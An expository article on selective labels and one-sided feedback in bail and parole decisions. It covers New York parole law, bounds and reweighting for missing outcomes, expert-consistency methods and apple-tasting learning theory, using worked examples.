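# Selective labels and one-sided feedback in judging detention decisions

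## Release decisions and the outcomes they leave unrecorded

Selective labels are data in which an outcome appears only for people who received one of the possible decisions. In the standard example, from criminal justice, a judge or parole board decides whether to detain or release someone, partly by predicting what the person would do if released. The prediction can be checked only if the person is released, by seeing whether the police make a new arrest and whether a defendant comes to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) defined the problem this way, using bail as its example. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data researchers use to evaluate a decision system therefore come from that same system.

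The same gap affects the people who make these decisions. They learn from one-sided feedback, meaning they can find out whether a decision was right only when they release someone. This may make them more cautious over time, because visible failures lead them to tighten their standard for release and no comparable feedback leads them to loosen it.

### Bail, parole and risk scores

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) describes bail as the conditional release of the accused before trial, usually on a promise to appear in court and sometimes on payment of financial security. A defendant who cannot raise the money generally stays in jail, much as if the judge had refused release. Such defendants are about a third of the people held before trial in the United States.

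Parole comes after conviction. Under an indeterminate sentence, such as "15 years to life", the court sets a minimum and a maximum term. Once the prisoner has served the minimum, a parole board may order release under supervision. In New York, roughly 10,000 people a year come before the board.

Both kinds of decision-maker now often see a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or miss court if released. Either outcome within a set period after release is called a failure. To use the score in a decision, someone must choose a release threshold, the highest estimated risk at which the decision-maker will still release. A score at or below the threshold supports release, and a higher score supports detention. A human who detains someone despite a score that supports release makes a cautious override, and one who releases someone despite a score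 that supports detention makes a lenient override.

New York shows how little a risk score can constrain parole decisions. The state's parole board had tended to focus on the original crime. According to Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, the legislature amended the parole law in 2011 to make the board focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. The board adopted COMPAS, a commercial instrument that combines fixed facts, such as age at conviction, with changeable ones, such as education and plans for life after prison.

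The statutory wording is milder than that purpose. The amendment took effect on 1 October 2011, as the court noted in *Matter of Belgrave v NYS Bd. of Parole*. The current text, *State board of parole; functions, powers and duties* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires the board to adopt written procedures that incorporate "risk and needs principles" and "assist" its members. A companion section, *Procedures for the conduct of the work of the state board of parole* (2025), sets a three-part test for release. The board must consider whether there is a "reasonable probability" that the person will stay within the law, whether release is compatible with the welfare of society, and whether it would "so deprecate the seriousness" of the crime as to undermine respect for law. COMPAS is relevant mainly to the first part and not at all to the third.

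Since September 2017 a state regulation, *Parole release decision-making* in N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs., has also required the board to be "guided by" the scores. If the board denies release against the scores, it must name the scale it departed from and give an individual reason. The regulation does not require the same explanation when the board grants release against the scores.

The board can meet that burden without disputing the forecast. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examines 168 transcripts of hearings at which the board denied parole to people serving life sentences. In 85% of them, the person had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. Commissioners justified 60% of the denials by the original crime alone, 10% by public safety alone and 30% by both. One panel acknowledged the low scores and wrote that "these factors must be weighed against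 the magnitude of your crime". The transcripts came from an organisation that helps people prepare for parole, and the sample contains no grants, so these percentages cannot show how often the board overrides a low score.

A pending bill, *Senate Bill S1861* (2025), would narrow the board's discretion by making the score presumptive evidence of risk and requiring the board to justify in detail any decision to "override" it on risk. Legislators have introduced versions of the bill in every session since 2015–2016, but none has passed.

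### Four cases and three kinds of record

Two decisions and two possible courses of conduct give four cases.

| Decision | Conduct at liberty, actual or hypothetical | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Fails | A new arrest or a missed court date |
| Released | Succeeds | A follow-up period without one |
| Detained | Would have failed | Time in custody |
| Detained | Would have succeeded | Time in custody |

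The counterfactual outcome is what a detained person would have done if released at the time of the decision. Detaining someone who would not have failed is an unnecessary denial. In the files, it looks the same as detaining someone who would have committed a crime the following week.

Bail records can mislead more than missing data would, because they contain an entry for detained defendants that looks like an outcome. Steging and Zbiegień examined 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. Among defendants denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. Where the court had set bail and the defendant had not paid it in full, the defendant appeared in 99.3% of cases. Jailers brought these defendants to court, so the figures don't show that the people judges trusted least were the most reliable. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*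 (2025), which analyses bail in New York City, defines pretrial misconduct as zero for anyone in detention.

A computer model that learns from such records needs some rule for the detained cases. Steging and Zbiegień compared five:

- keep the recorded appearances, as if everyone in detention would have come to court anyway;
- mark every detained defendant as a failure, as if the judges had always been right;
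- drop the detained cases;
- drop them, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones;
- copy outcomes from the 52 most similar cases with a known outcome.

Across three types of model, the choice of rule changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Dropping detained people's cases gave nearly the same results with and without the extra weighting, but this agreement is weak evidence that either rule is right, since both use only data from released people. Accuracy tests on the historical data cannot show which rule is right, because the outcomes needed to compare them do not exist.

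Inferring the outcomes of prisoners who were denied release from those of similar prisoners who were released is unreliable, because a board may act on facts missing from the data, such as demeanour at a hearing. Laqueur and Copus explain that if such facts both make release less likely and go with higher risk, predictions based on released prisoners will understate the risk of the rest. The predictions can also overstate that risk, if the facts that made release less likely go with lower risk.

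### An example with 1,000 prisoners

Suppose a parole board hears 1,000 cases. Going by the score, the board would release 480 of the prisoners and detain 520. It actually releases 180 of the 480 and denies parole to the other 300. It also releases 20 of the 520.

| | Released | Failed after release | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score favoured release (480) | 180 | 27 (15%) | 300 (cautious overrides) |
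| Score favoured detention (520) | 20 (lenient overrides) | 8 (40%) | 500 |
| All (1,000) | 200 | 35 (17.5%) | 800 |

The overall release rate of 20% is close to the actual rate in New York from 2012 to 2015, which Laqueur and Copus put at just under 20%.

Someone who reviews this board's work can list 35 failures. Eight of them followed a lenient override, and the reviewer can ask in each case why the board ignored the score. No one can make a similar list of errors for the 300 cautious overrides, which are fifteen times as numerous as the lenient ones. Without further assumptions, the number of unnecessary denials among them could be anywhere from 0 to 300. The score favoured releasing both these 300 people and the 180 who were released, but the 15% failure rate of the 180 can be applied to the 300 only if the board chose between the two groups on grounds unrelated to risk. If commissioners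 noticed real warning signs in the 300, the true rate would be higher.

The 500 prisoners whom both the board and the score would detain pose the same problem. Agreement between the two does not mean that denying release was necessary, and the only known outcomes among people the score would detain are those of the 20 whom the board released as exceptions.

The risk score can't substitute for the missing outcomes either. *Psychological AI*, a review of how algorithms might borrow from human psychology, reports that COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. When a judge detains someone despite a low score, either the judge's prediction or the score's could be wrong.

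### Two meanings of error

People who call a release decision a mistake may mean that the person's conduct proved it wrong, or that the decision broke the policy the decision-maker was supposed to follow. Suppose the policy is to release prisoners whose risk of committing a crime is below 20%. If the board releases a prisoner with a 10% risk who then commits a robbery, the outcome is bad, but the decision followed the policy. Whoever set the threshold accepted that one in ten such releases would lead to a crime. Denying release at a 30% risk also follows the policy, although seven in ten of the people denied would not have committed a crime. Denying release at a 10% risk breaks the policy, even in the one case in ten where it prevents a crime.

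*Triage Score* (2026), which proposes a risk instrument for people under arrest, formalises the outcome-based meaning as regret. The regret from detaining someone depends on what would have happened under release, and is greater if the person would have stayed out of trouble. This matches how most people think about needless imprisonment, but calculating it requires knowing what would have happened under the decision not taken, which no file records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that such quantities depend on a person's outcomes under both decisions, and that data cannot determine them without added assumptions.

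The policy-based meaning requires only a threshold and a sound estimate of risk for people of a given kind. But for detained people, that estimate comes from people whom someone chose to release, so missing outcomes are a problem here too.

The two meanings diverge most when the failure is rare. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how often a "high risk" flag for violence would be correct. Let π be the base rate, the share of all defendants who would be rearrested for a violent felony. Let LR be the likelihood ratio: how many times more often the tool flags a person who would go on to fail than a person who would not. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of flagged people who would fail:

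share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

With a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, which Pollanen considers typical of current tools, 11% of flagged people would commit a violent offence if released. A court that detained everyone with a flag would hold about eight people unnecessarily for each violent offence it prevented.

Whether they would also be wrong as policy depends on how much risk justifies detention, and American law has not settled on a threshold. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who concluded that the risk must be substantially above 50%. By that standard the court should release all nine, including the one who will offend, but with a threshold of 10% it should hold them all.

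The 3% base rate comes from released defendants, and judges presumably detained more dangerous people. This makes the argument less conservative, not more conservative as Pollanen describes it, because flags are correct more often when the base rate is higher. A robustness check in the same paper, which doubles the base rate, is a better defence. At 6%, the formula implies that about 20% of flags are correct, so about four in five of the detentions would still be unnecessary.

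New York law allows the parole board to deny release to a prisoner whose risk is below any plausible threshold if it considers the crime too serious. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge that comparing the board's decisions with a purely risk-based policy therefore evaluates the law as well as the commissioners.

### Outcomes lost, delayed or never seen

When a defendant is detained before trial, no one can later observe what they would have done if released, because the period that matters, from the bail decision to the end of the case, has passed. Some defendants get out partway through, for instance when a relative finds the bail money, but their conduct after release covers only the rest of that period.

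When a prison sentence has an end date, denying parole delays the outcome. New York's board must set a new hearing within 24 months of a denial, and some people are released then. Others stay in prison until their maximum sentence ends. Laqueur and Copus traced three years of arrest records for 6,784 people who were denied parole between 2012 and 2015 and left prison after their sentences expired. These records helped them check their estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate.

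A person's behavior after a later release is only a proxy for how they would have behaved if the board had not denied release. By the time they leave, they are older, have served more time, and may return to different housing, work or supervision. A clean record after the sentence expires is therefore consistent with the denial having been necessary when the board made it.

Many New York prisoners leave prison without the parole board's agreement. Conditional release, which happens when a prisoner reaches a set date, accounted for about 43% of releases as of 1 May 2026, compared with roughly 41% for parole, according to the Correctional Association of New York's *CANY Releases New Interactive Dashboard on State Prison Releases* (2026). Not all of these conditional releases followed a parole denial, because people with fixed terms also leave this way and many of them never faced a discretionary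 parole decision.

The outcome for a prisoner serving life may never be observed, because the sentence has no expiry date and a person refused by every panel dies in prison. All 122 people in the transcripts that Heller and colleagues read were serving life sentences. Some may persuade a later panel, perhaps decades after the first refusal. Their outcomes can then be observed, but only because commissioners chose to release them, so the records of freed life prisoners also have selective labels.

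## What can and cannot be calculated when outcomes are missing

D is the decision, coded 1 for release and 0 for detention. X stands for the recorded facts about a person, such as age, charge and past convictions, and Z for the unrecorded information that only the judge or commissioner had. Y* is the person's conduct if released at the time of the decision, coded 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The file records this outcome as Y, which equals Y* when D = 1 and is blank when D = 0.

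Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* and proposed a way around it, called contraction, that uses differences between decision-makers. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, trace the statistical difficulty to earlier work by economists in the 1970s, which mostly dealt with continuous outcomes.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing outcomes. Some exist for everyone but stay hidden, such as an infection that no doctor has tested for. Others come about only when the decision-maker says yes, such as a defendant's conduct at liberty, which requires release.

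If the board had released everyone, the overall failure rate would have been a weighted average:

P(Y* = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 0)

The vertical bar means "among people with". The records contain the share released, the share detained and the failure rate of the released. The last term, the failure rate of the detained, is missing, and nothing in the records limits it. An analyst could mark all the missing outcomes as failures or all as successes, and either choice would be consistent with the recorded outcomes. Any single figure for the failure rate of the detained therefore depends on an assumption.

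### Bounds for the 1,000 cases

In the example of a board that hears 1,000 cases, 35 of the 200 released prisoners failed and 800 stayed in prison. If none of the 800 would have failed, the overall failure rate is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%. If all of them would have failed, it is 835 in 1,000, or 83.5%. The gap between these bounds is 80 percentage points, the share of prisoners the board denied, so hearing ten times as many cases would not by itself narrow it.

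Lenient overrides have a known failure rate of 40%, but the share of cautious overrides that were unnecessary could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The records also don't show whether the board would have done better to follow the score. Releasing all 480 prisoners whom the score favoured would have led to between 27 and 327 failures, a rate of 5.6% to 68.1%. Of the prisoners the board released, 17.5% failed, which is within that range.

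Researchers have applied bounds to criminal justice since at least the 1990s. Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects*, bounded the effect of sentencing on reoffending. They showed how the bounds changed with each assumption, so they could trace disagreements about the size of an effect, and even its direction, to different assumptions.

A fairly modest assumption can narrow the bounds a great deal. Suppose the 300 low-risk prisoners whom the board denied would fail at no more than twice the 15% rate of the 180 it released. Then at most 30% of them, or 90, would have failed, and at least 210 of the denials were unnecessary.

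This minimum is an expected number. If each of the 300 people had exactly a 30% risk, the actual count would typically differ from it by about eight in either direction by chance. The 15% is an estimate from only 180 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Doubling the top of that interval gives a 40% risk, which lowers the minimum to about 180 unnecessary denials.

The result depends heavily on the multiple:

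| Highest failure rate of the 300, as a multiple of 15% | Highest failure rate | Fewest unnecessary denials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 255 |
| 2 | 30% | 210 |
| 3 | 45% | 165 |
| 4 | 60% | 120 |
| 6⅔ | 100% | 0 |

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turned this reasoning into a general method. For people with recorded facts x, they define δ(x) as the failure rate of the detained minus the failure rate of the released. The analyst chooses the lowest and highest plausible values of δ(x), and the failure rate of everyone with those facts follows:

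overall rate = rate among the released + share detained × δ(x)

Of the 480 prisoners whom the score favoured, 300 (62.5%) were detained. With a multiple of 2, δ is at most 15 percentage points, so the overall rate is at most 15% + 0.625 × 15%, or 24.4%. If δ is zero, the overall rate is 15%. If δ can take any possible value, the overall rate can again be anywhere from 5.6% to 68.1%.

The multiple formalises an approach researchers were already using. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) evaluated a bail algorithm without outcomes for the defendants whom judges detained. Rambachan and colleagues note that one of that paper's checks varied how far the detained defendants' rate of missed court dates might differ from that of released defendants.

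Analysts can also use the method to calculate how large hidden differences would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues call this size the breakdown level and illustrate it with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences between funded and unfunded applicants, a standard credit score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear.

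Two easily confused claims about the parole example have very different breakdown levels. The claim that most of the 300 denials were unnecessary holds unless those prisoners would fail at a rate of 50% or more, which is 3.3 times the rate among released prisoners. The claim that following the score would have lowered the failure rate below the board's 17.5% is much more fragile. It no longer holds once the failure rate among the 300 reaches 19%, only 1.27 times the rate among released prisoners.

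The method's obvious weakness is that someone has to choose the multiple. Outcomes from released people cannot confirm the choice, and an analyst who picks a low multiple will get bounds that look more precise than they should. Multiples also become less useful as risk rises. For the 500 prisoners whom both the board and the score would detain, the comparison rate is 40%, so a multiple of 2.5 already gives an upper bound of 100% on their failure rate.

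Other evidence can sometimes replace the choice of multiple. Rambachan and colleagues describe one option, a proxy, which is a related outcome that is available for everyone. For example, lenders can see whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. A parole researcher might use serious misconduct in prison. Suppose the proxy matches the real outcome for 85% of released prisoners, and 10% of the 300 denied prisoners have a misconduct record. If the proxy is equally informative for both groups, then 15% of the 300 have records that don't match how they would behave outside prison. The failure rate is highest, at 25%, if all the mismatches are people with clean records who would fail. It is lowest, at 5%, if the mismatches include everyone with a misconduct record. So between 225 and 285 of the denials were unnecessary.

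The assumption that the proxy is equally informative for denied and released prisoners could easily be wrong. If commissioners deny parole to some well-behaved prisoners because they suspect the good behaviour is for show, a clean record is less informative among the denied than among the released. Researchers can also calculate bounds without a proxy, by comparing judges who receive similar cases.

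### Reweighting by recorded facts

Many standard corrections make the stronger assumption that released and detained people with the same recorded facts would fail at the same rate. This sets the multiple to exactly 1 for each kind of person. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random, given X". Detained people may still be riskier as a group, as long as the recorded facts account for the difference.

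Suppose the 480 prisoners whom the score favoured differ in one relevant recorded fact, their age:

| | Released | Failed after release | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older (200) | 120 | 12 (10%) | 80 |
| Younger (280) | 60 | 15 (25%) | 220 |
| All (480) | 180 | 27 (15%) | 300 |

The board released 60% of the older prisoners but only 21% of the younger ones, so the 15% failure rate is based mostly on older people. Reweighting corrects for this by weighting each released person by 1 divided by the release rate for their age group. Each older released prisoner counts as 1.67 people, and each younger one as 4.67. The 12 older failures then count as 20 and the 15 younger failures as 70, for a total of 90 failures among the 480 prisoners, or 18.75%. Subtracting the 27 known failures leaves 63 expected among the 300 prisoners the board denied. By this estimate, 237 of the denials were unnecessary,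 compared with 255 if the 15% rate is applied to all 300.

The correction would be valid if cases were decided by lottery. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes a rule that sets a release probability from the recorded facts and then decides each case by a random draw. Released and detained people with the same recorded facts would then differ only by chance. Commissioners who interview prisoners and read their letters do not decide this way.

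Reweighting also requires positivity, or overlap, which means that every kind of person must have some chance of release. If the board never releases people of a certain kind, no released person can stand in for them. Rambachan and colleagues need the condition too, because without it there is no released group whose failure rate an analyst could multiply.

Positivity often fails where release depends on a prediction of risk. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the cases humans find easiest to classify as dangerous are the ones whose outcomes are never observed. The law can have the same effect. They note that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. A model can still estimate risk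 for such defendants, but only by extending patterns from other people.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of how training only on accepted cases can go badly wrong. A model with one adjustable number accepts only one kind of applicant, and everyone it accepts has the same outcome. Raising the number always improves the model's fit to these cases, so training pushes it to the largest value allowed, regardless of what is true of the applicants the model never accepts.

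Estimates also become unstable when positivity nearly fails. In the parole example, each of the 20 prisoners released by lenient override represents 26 people. One more failure among those 20 would raise the estimated number of failures among all 520 prisoners whom the score favoured detaining from 208 to 234.

### Unrecorded information

Reweighting cannot correct for facts that are absent from the data. Of the 280 younger prisoners in the table, the board released 60 and denied 220. If it had chosen the 60 at random, about 25% of the other 220, or 55 people, would also have failed if released.

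Now suppose the commissioners noticed at the hearings that 120 of the 280 prisoners were still making threats, and denied all 120. If released, 60% of them would fail. Of the other 160, 25% would fail if released. The board released 60 of these at random and denied 100. The number of denied prisoners who would have failed is now 72 + 25, or 97.

The file shows 60 releases, 15 failures and 220 denials in both situations. Reweighting uses only the file, so in both it estimates that 55 of the 220 people denied release would have failed. More data or a better model of the recorded facts would not help. Liu and colleagues call knowledge missing from the recorded facts "soft information", and their examples include interviews, free text and unlogged history.

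A risk score has the same limitation if its developers train it only on released people. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' notation, the developers want P(Y* = 1 | X), the risk for anyone with facts X, but the model estimates P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk for only those among them whom a human chose to release. In the example with threats, the model would understate the risk for younger prisoners, assigning them 25% when the true rate for all 280 is 40% (112 failures).

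The error can also go the other way. Suppose the commissioners denied the same number of prisoners, but for a reason associated with low risk. For example, victims' families might have opposed release in 120 cases, most of them old and notorious, and only 5% of these prisoners would have failed if released. Then 6 of these 120 and 25 of the other 100 denied prisoners would have failed, or 31 of 220. The true rate for the 280 is about 16%, so a score of 25% overstates it.

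Which error is more likely depends on whether judges' private reasons correlate with how dangerous defendants are. Judges who respond mainly to irrelevant details may cause little bias in either direction.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) finds that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can favour the group that the decision-makers discriminated against, contrary to the common belief that it will inherit their bias. This can happen when the decision-makers use information that was not recorded. Suppose two groups have the same recorded facts, and half of each group has a hidden risk of 10% and half a hidden risk of 40%. A judge who can see the difference releases everyone in the favoured group, and 25% of them fail. The judge releases only the safer half of the other group, and 10% of them fail. A score trained on these outcomes gives the second group the lower risk, although the true average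 is 25% in both.

The paper calls this "bias reversal". It requires selective labels, a judge who holds one group to a stricter standard, and unrecorded information that helps the judge predict failure. Without that information, the judge would not be picking out the safer members of the group, and the reversal would disappear.

Missing outcomes can also distort comparisons of fairness between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that a disparity measured only among accepted people is a flawed target when the measure depends on the outcome. It proposes predicting the missing outcomes, then measuring disparity in the whole population. This helps if the predictions are sound for rejected people, but the original problem returns if the prediction model learned only from accepted people.

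Selection can even make equally risky defendants look different from one court to another. If people with the same recorded facts are equally risky in two counties, but judges in one county release only those who make a good impression, the observed failure rates will differ. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes this as an apparent shift in the link between facts and outcomes. Its method evaluates a score before a new jurisdiction adopts it, correcting for differences in population and for missing outcomes. The method is doubly robust, meaning that it uses one model to predict outcomes and another to predict selection, and an accurate model can offset errors in the other. This protects against a poor model of the recorded facts but not against soft information, because the method assumes that selection depends only on recorded features.

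### Filling in outcomes where experts agree

When positivity fails because experts always make the same decision, their agreement might itself be evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using it in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the human decision from the recorded facts. This involves no missing data, since every case has a decision.
2. Find the cases where the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome. For these, enter the experts' presumed prediction as if it were the true outcome.
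3. Reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

They tested the method on a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether a report warrants investigation. The outcome is whether the child is removed from home within two years, and it is available only for reports that were investigated. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables for each.

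On the real data, the method made almost no difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers rejected few reports with near-certainty. The researchers then built a partly artificial dataset in which the workers' confident rejections were always correct. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the rejected ones, and the added outcomes corrected this. An accuracy test that used only investigated reports did not reveal the failure. The experiment is not evidence that real experts are right when they agree, because the researchers had built that into the data.

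Usually only one expert sees each case, so a confident prediction of the decision might reflect the habits of a single worker who handles most cases of that kind. In a later version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat the experts as consistent only where the prediction does not depend mainly on a small group of them. On the hotline data, this improved precision for cases that workers treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals from home tended to miss.

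The method assumes that when experts agree, they are correct. The 2021 paper acknowledges that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. It suggests checking whether learning from the experts would lead to very different treatment of demographic groups, but does not present this check as conclusive.

The assumption is particularly awkward for detention decisions. Suppose the score's recommendation is the only recorded fact in the parole example. The board released 20 of the 520 prisoners whose scores favoured detention, or 3.8%, which is under the 5% cutoff. The method would therefore record the other 500 as failures, even though 12 of the 20 released prisoners succeeded. An analyst counting unnecessary denials would find none among the 500, because the method assumes that all of them would have failed.

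The original paper also assumes that each decision rests on a prediction of the outcome. Denials based only on the seriousness of the crime, and detentions that a statute requires, reflect no expert knowledge about what the person would do.

Asking experts avoids part of this problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where the treatment decision determines whether doctors see the outcome. It applies ordinary accuracy measures to cases where the outcome is certain and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened in the rest. These experts are at least estimating the missing outcome, whereas a parole denial may reflect other considerations. But their estimates are still guesses, and parole commissioners would have learned to make such guesses from the same one-sided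 records.

### Recent work on inference

Some newer methods allow for unrecorded information without requiring anyone to guess its effect. Khan and colleagues use two equations. In the bail case, a judge releases a defendant if a weighted sum of recorded facts exceeds a hidden quantity U, and a released defendant comes to court if another weighted sum exceeds a hidden quantity V. U and V may be related, so unrecorded facts that impress the judge can also make a defendant more likely to come to court.

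The recorded facts then give a clue about the unrecorded ones. If a judge released a defendant whose file made release very unlikely, something outside the file probably favoured release. The method estimates how strongly each file favoured release, then compares released people with similar estimates, so that selection affects them all about equally. It is designed for files with many variables and does not assume a particular statistical distribution for the hidden quantities.

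The correction assumes that the facts combine as a weighted sum and that the hidden quantities are independent of all the recorded facts. The second assumption is hard to defend for court decisions. Demeanour may matter more to a judge when the charge is violent, and young defendants may have less predictable lives than older ones. In either case, what a surprising release implies depends on the recorded facts, and the correction can give wrong results.

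The main output is also a set of weights showing how each fact affects the chance of coming to court. To turn these into a failure rate for detained defendants, a researcher would need to know how V is distributed in the whole population. Without a further assumption, the researcher can learn this only if some defendants had files that made release almost certain, because selection removes almost nobody from that group. A board that denies most applicants may have no such group.

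Liu and colleagues study a question that can sometimes be answered without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. They examine the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for each of two groups and the difference in how often it recommends a given decision for them. They call the best achievable combinations the fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is off the frontier if some alternative would do better on one of these measures without doing worse on the others. Being off the frontier can matter legally because, under American employment law, a hiring practice with unequal effects can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

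The paper's test assumes, in the existing algorithm's favor, that its decision was correct for everyone whose outcome is missing. If an alternative still performs better, it is better no matter how those people would have behaved. The paper shows how to construct such an alternative, which is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants of a certain kind, but judges release 70 of them, of whom 55 succeed and 15 fail. Detaining all 100 would be a mistake in at least 55 cases, while releasing them all would be a mistake in at most 45 (the 15 who failed, plus the 30 detained defendants if all of them would have failed). Release is therefore the more accurate recommendation, regardless of how the 30 would have behaved.

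This reasoning works only when more than half of all the people of some kind have a recorded outcome that contradicts the algorithm. It could be useful in a bail court that releases most defendants. In the parole example, only 12 of the 520 prisoners whom the score would detain have a recorded success, so the method cannot be used to fault the score. The measure of accuracy treats an unnecessary detention and a failure after release as equally bad, which many judges would reject. The result allows decision-makers any private reasons, but it excludes kinds of people whom nobody releases and kinds for whom only successes or only failures are recorded.

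To locate the frontier exactly rather than bound it, Liu and colleagues assume, as reweighting does, that outcomes are missing at random and that everyone has some chance of release. Their October 2026 draft develops the statistical theory for this case. Software and applications to real data are still to come.

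## Mathematical models of learning only from releases

The methods in the previous section start from a finished set of records. A working board is still adding to its records, and each time it denies release, it loses an outcome that could have informed later decisions. Computer scientists have used a model called apple tasting to work out how well the best possible learner could do under this condition. Organisation theorists have described what a more ordinary learner comes to believe, a result they call the hot stove effect.

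### Apple tasting

In the standard model of learning case by case, the learner hears the right answer after every decision. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, changed that one feature. Their model repeats four steps:

1. A case arrives with its recorded facts.
2. The learner accepts or rejects it.
3. If the learner accepts, it finds out whether the case was good. If it rejects, it finds out nothing.
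4. A wrong decision counts as a mistake whether or not the learner ever hears of it.

The name "apple tasting" comes from the example of someone who judges apples by their looks and can learn whether one is rotten only by biting into it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give predicting reoffending as another example in *Apple Tasting*, since a court can learn whether a prediction was right only if it releases the person.

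With full feedback, a learner can correct its rule after every mistake. Suppose such a learner would make at most A mistaken releases and B unnecessary denials before its rule was right. Without feedback on denials, the learner never sees an outcome showing that its rule wrongly denies people of some kind, so it can repeat the mistake for as long as such people keep arriving.

The remedy is to release some people whom the rule says to deny. When the rule favours release, the learner follows it. When the rule favours denial, the learner still releases with a small probability q. Over T cases,

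expected mistakes ≤ A + B/q + qT

The term B/q covers denials that go unnoticed. Each error in the rule persists until a chance release exposes it, after an average of about 1/q wrongful denials, and there are at most B such errors. The term qT covers chance releases that turn out badly. Lowering q reduces these failures but leaves errors hidden for longer. The sum of the two terms is smallest when q = √(B/T), which limits the expected mistakes to A + 2√(BT).

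With 10,000 cases and B = 4, the learner should release 2% of the people its rule would deny, and the limit on mistakes is A + 400. With a million cases, it should release 0.2% of them, and the limit is A + 4,000. The limit grows, but the part added to A falls from 4% of cases to 0.4%.

This version works only if B is known in advance. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes an adaptive rule from the 2000 paper. The probability of accepting a case that looks bad is √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of cases accepted so far. After 400 acceptances, the probability is 5% if there have been no mistakes and 10% if there have been three, because a rule that has often been wrong needs more checking.

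These formulas treat a failure after release and an unnecessary denial as equally bad. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, allow the two errors to be weighted differently. If a failure is w times as bad as an unnecessary denial, a decision-maker who knows the risks should release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + w). A release threshold of 15% corresponds to a w of about 5.7. The loss from chance releases in the formula above becomes wqT, and with this w the best q for 10,000 cases falls from 2% to about 0.8%. Someone who thinks failures are much worse than unnecessary denials should therefore experiment less, but not stop entirely.

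### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Suppose 10,000 prisoners fall into 100 recognisable kinds, with 100 people in each. At most one kind is safe to release, and everyone else would fail. A learner with full feedback makes at most one mistake, because it denies everyone until the feedback shows that a denied person would have succeeded, and from then on it releases people of that kind.

With one-sided feedback, the learner can find out about a kind of person only by releasing someone of that kind. Trying every kind can lead to about 100 failures, while never trying the safe kind results in 100 unnecessary denials. Either way, the learner makes around √T mistakes, and Raman and colleagues prove that randomizing the decisions can reduce this number only by a constant factor.

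The difficulty disappears in the reverse case, where at most one kind of person is dangerous and all the others are safe. The learner can release everyone until someone fails, then deny release to everyone of that kind, so it makes at most one mistake even with one-sided feedback. Missing outcomes therefore do the most harm when denial is the default.

Raman and colleagues show that these examples are typical. If some rule classifies every case correctly, the worst-case number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on which rules the learner considers possible. The √T case never arises with full feedback.

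No rule classifies every prisoner correctly, since people with the same recorded facts behave differently. For such noisy outcomes, Raman and colleagues count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best available rule. They find that this number is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T) in the worst case. L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that the best non-random learner with full feedback would make in the worst case if a perfect rule existed. The lower limit applies even with full feedback, so one-sided feedback increases the worst-case number of extra mistakes by at most a logarithmic factor.

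This penalty is surprisingly small, but only a learner that keeps experimenting can achieve it. The algorithm gives every case a minimum chance of release and then reweights the observed outcomes, which is valid because it sets the odds of release itself. With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 cases, that minimum would be about 1.5%.

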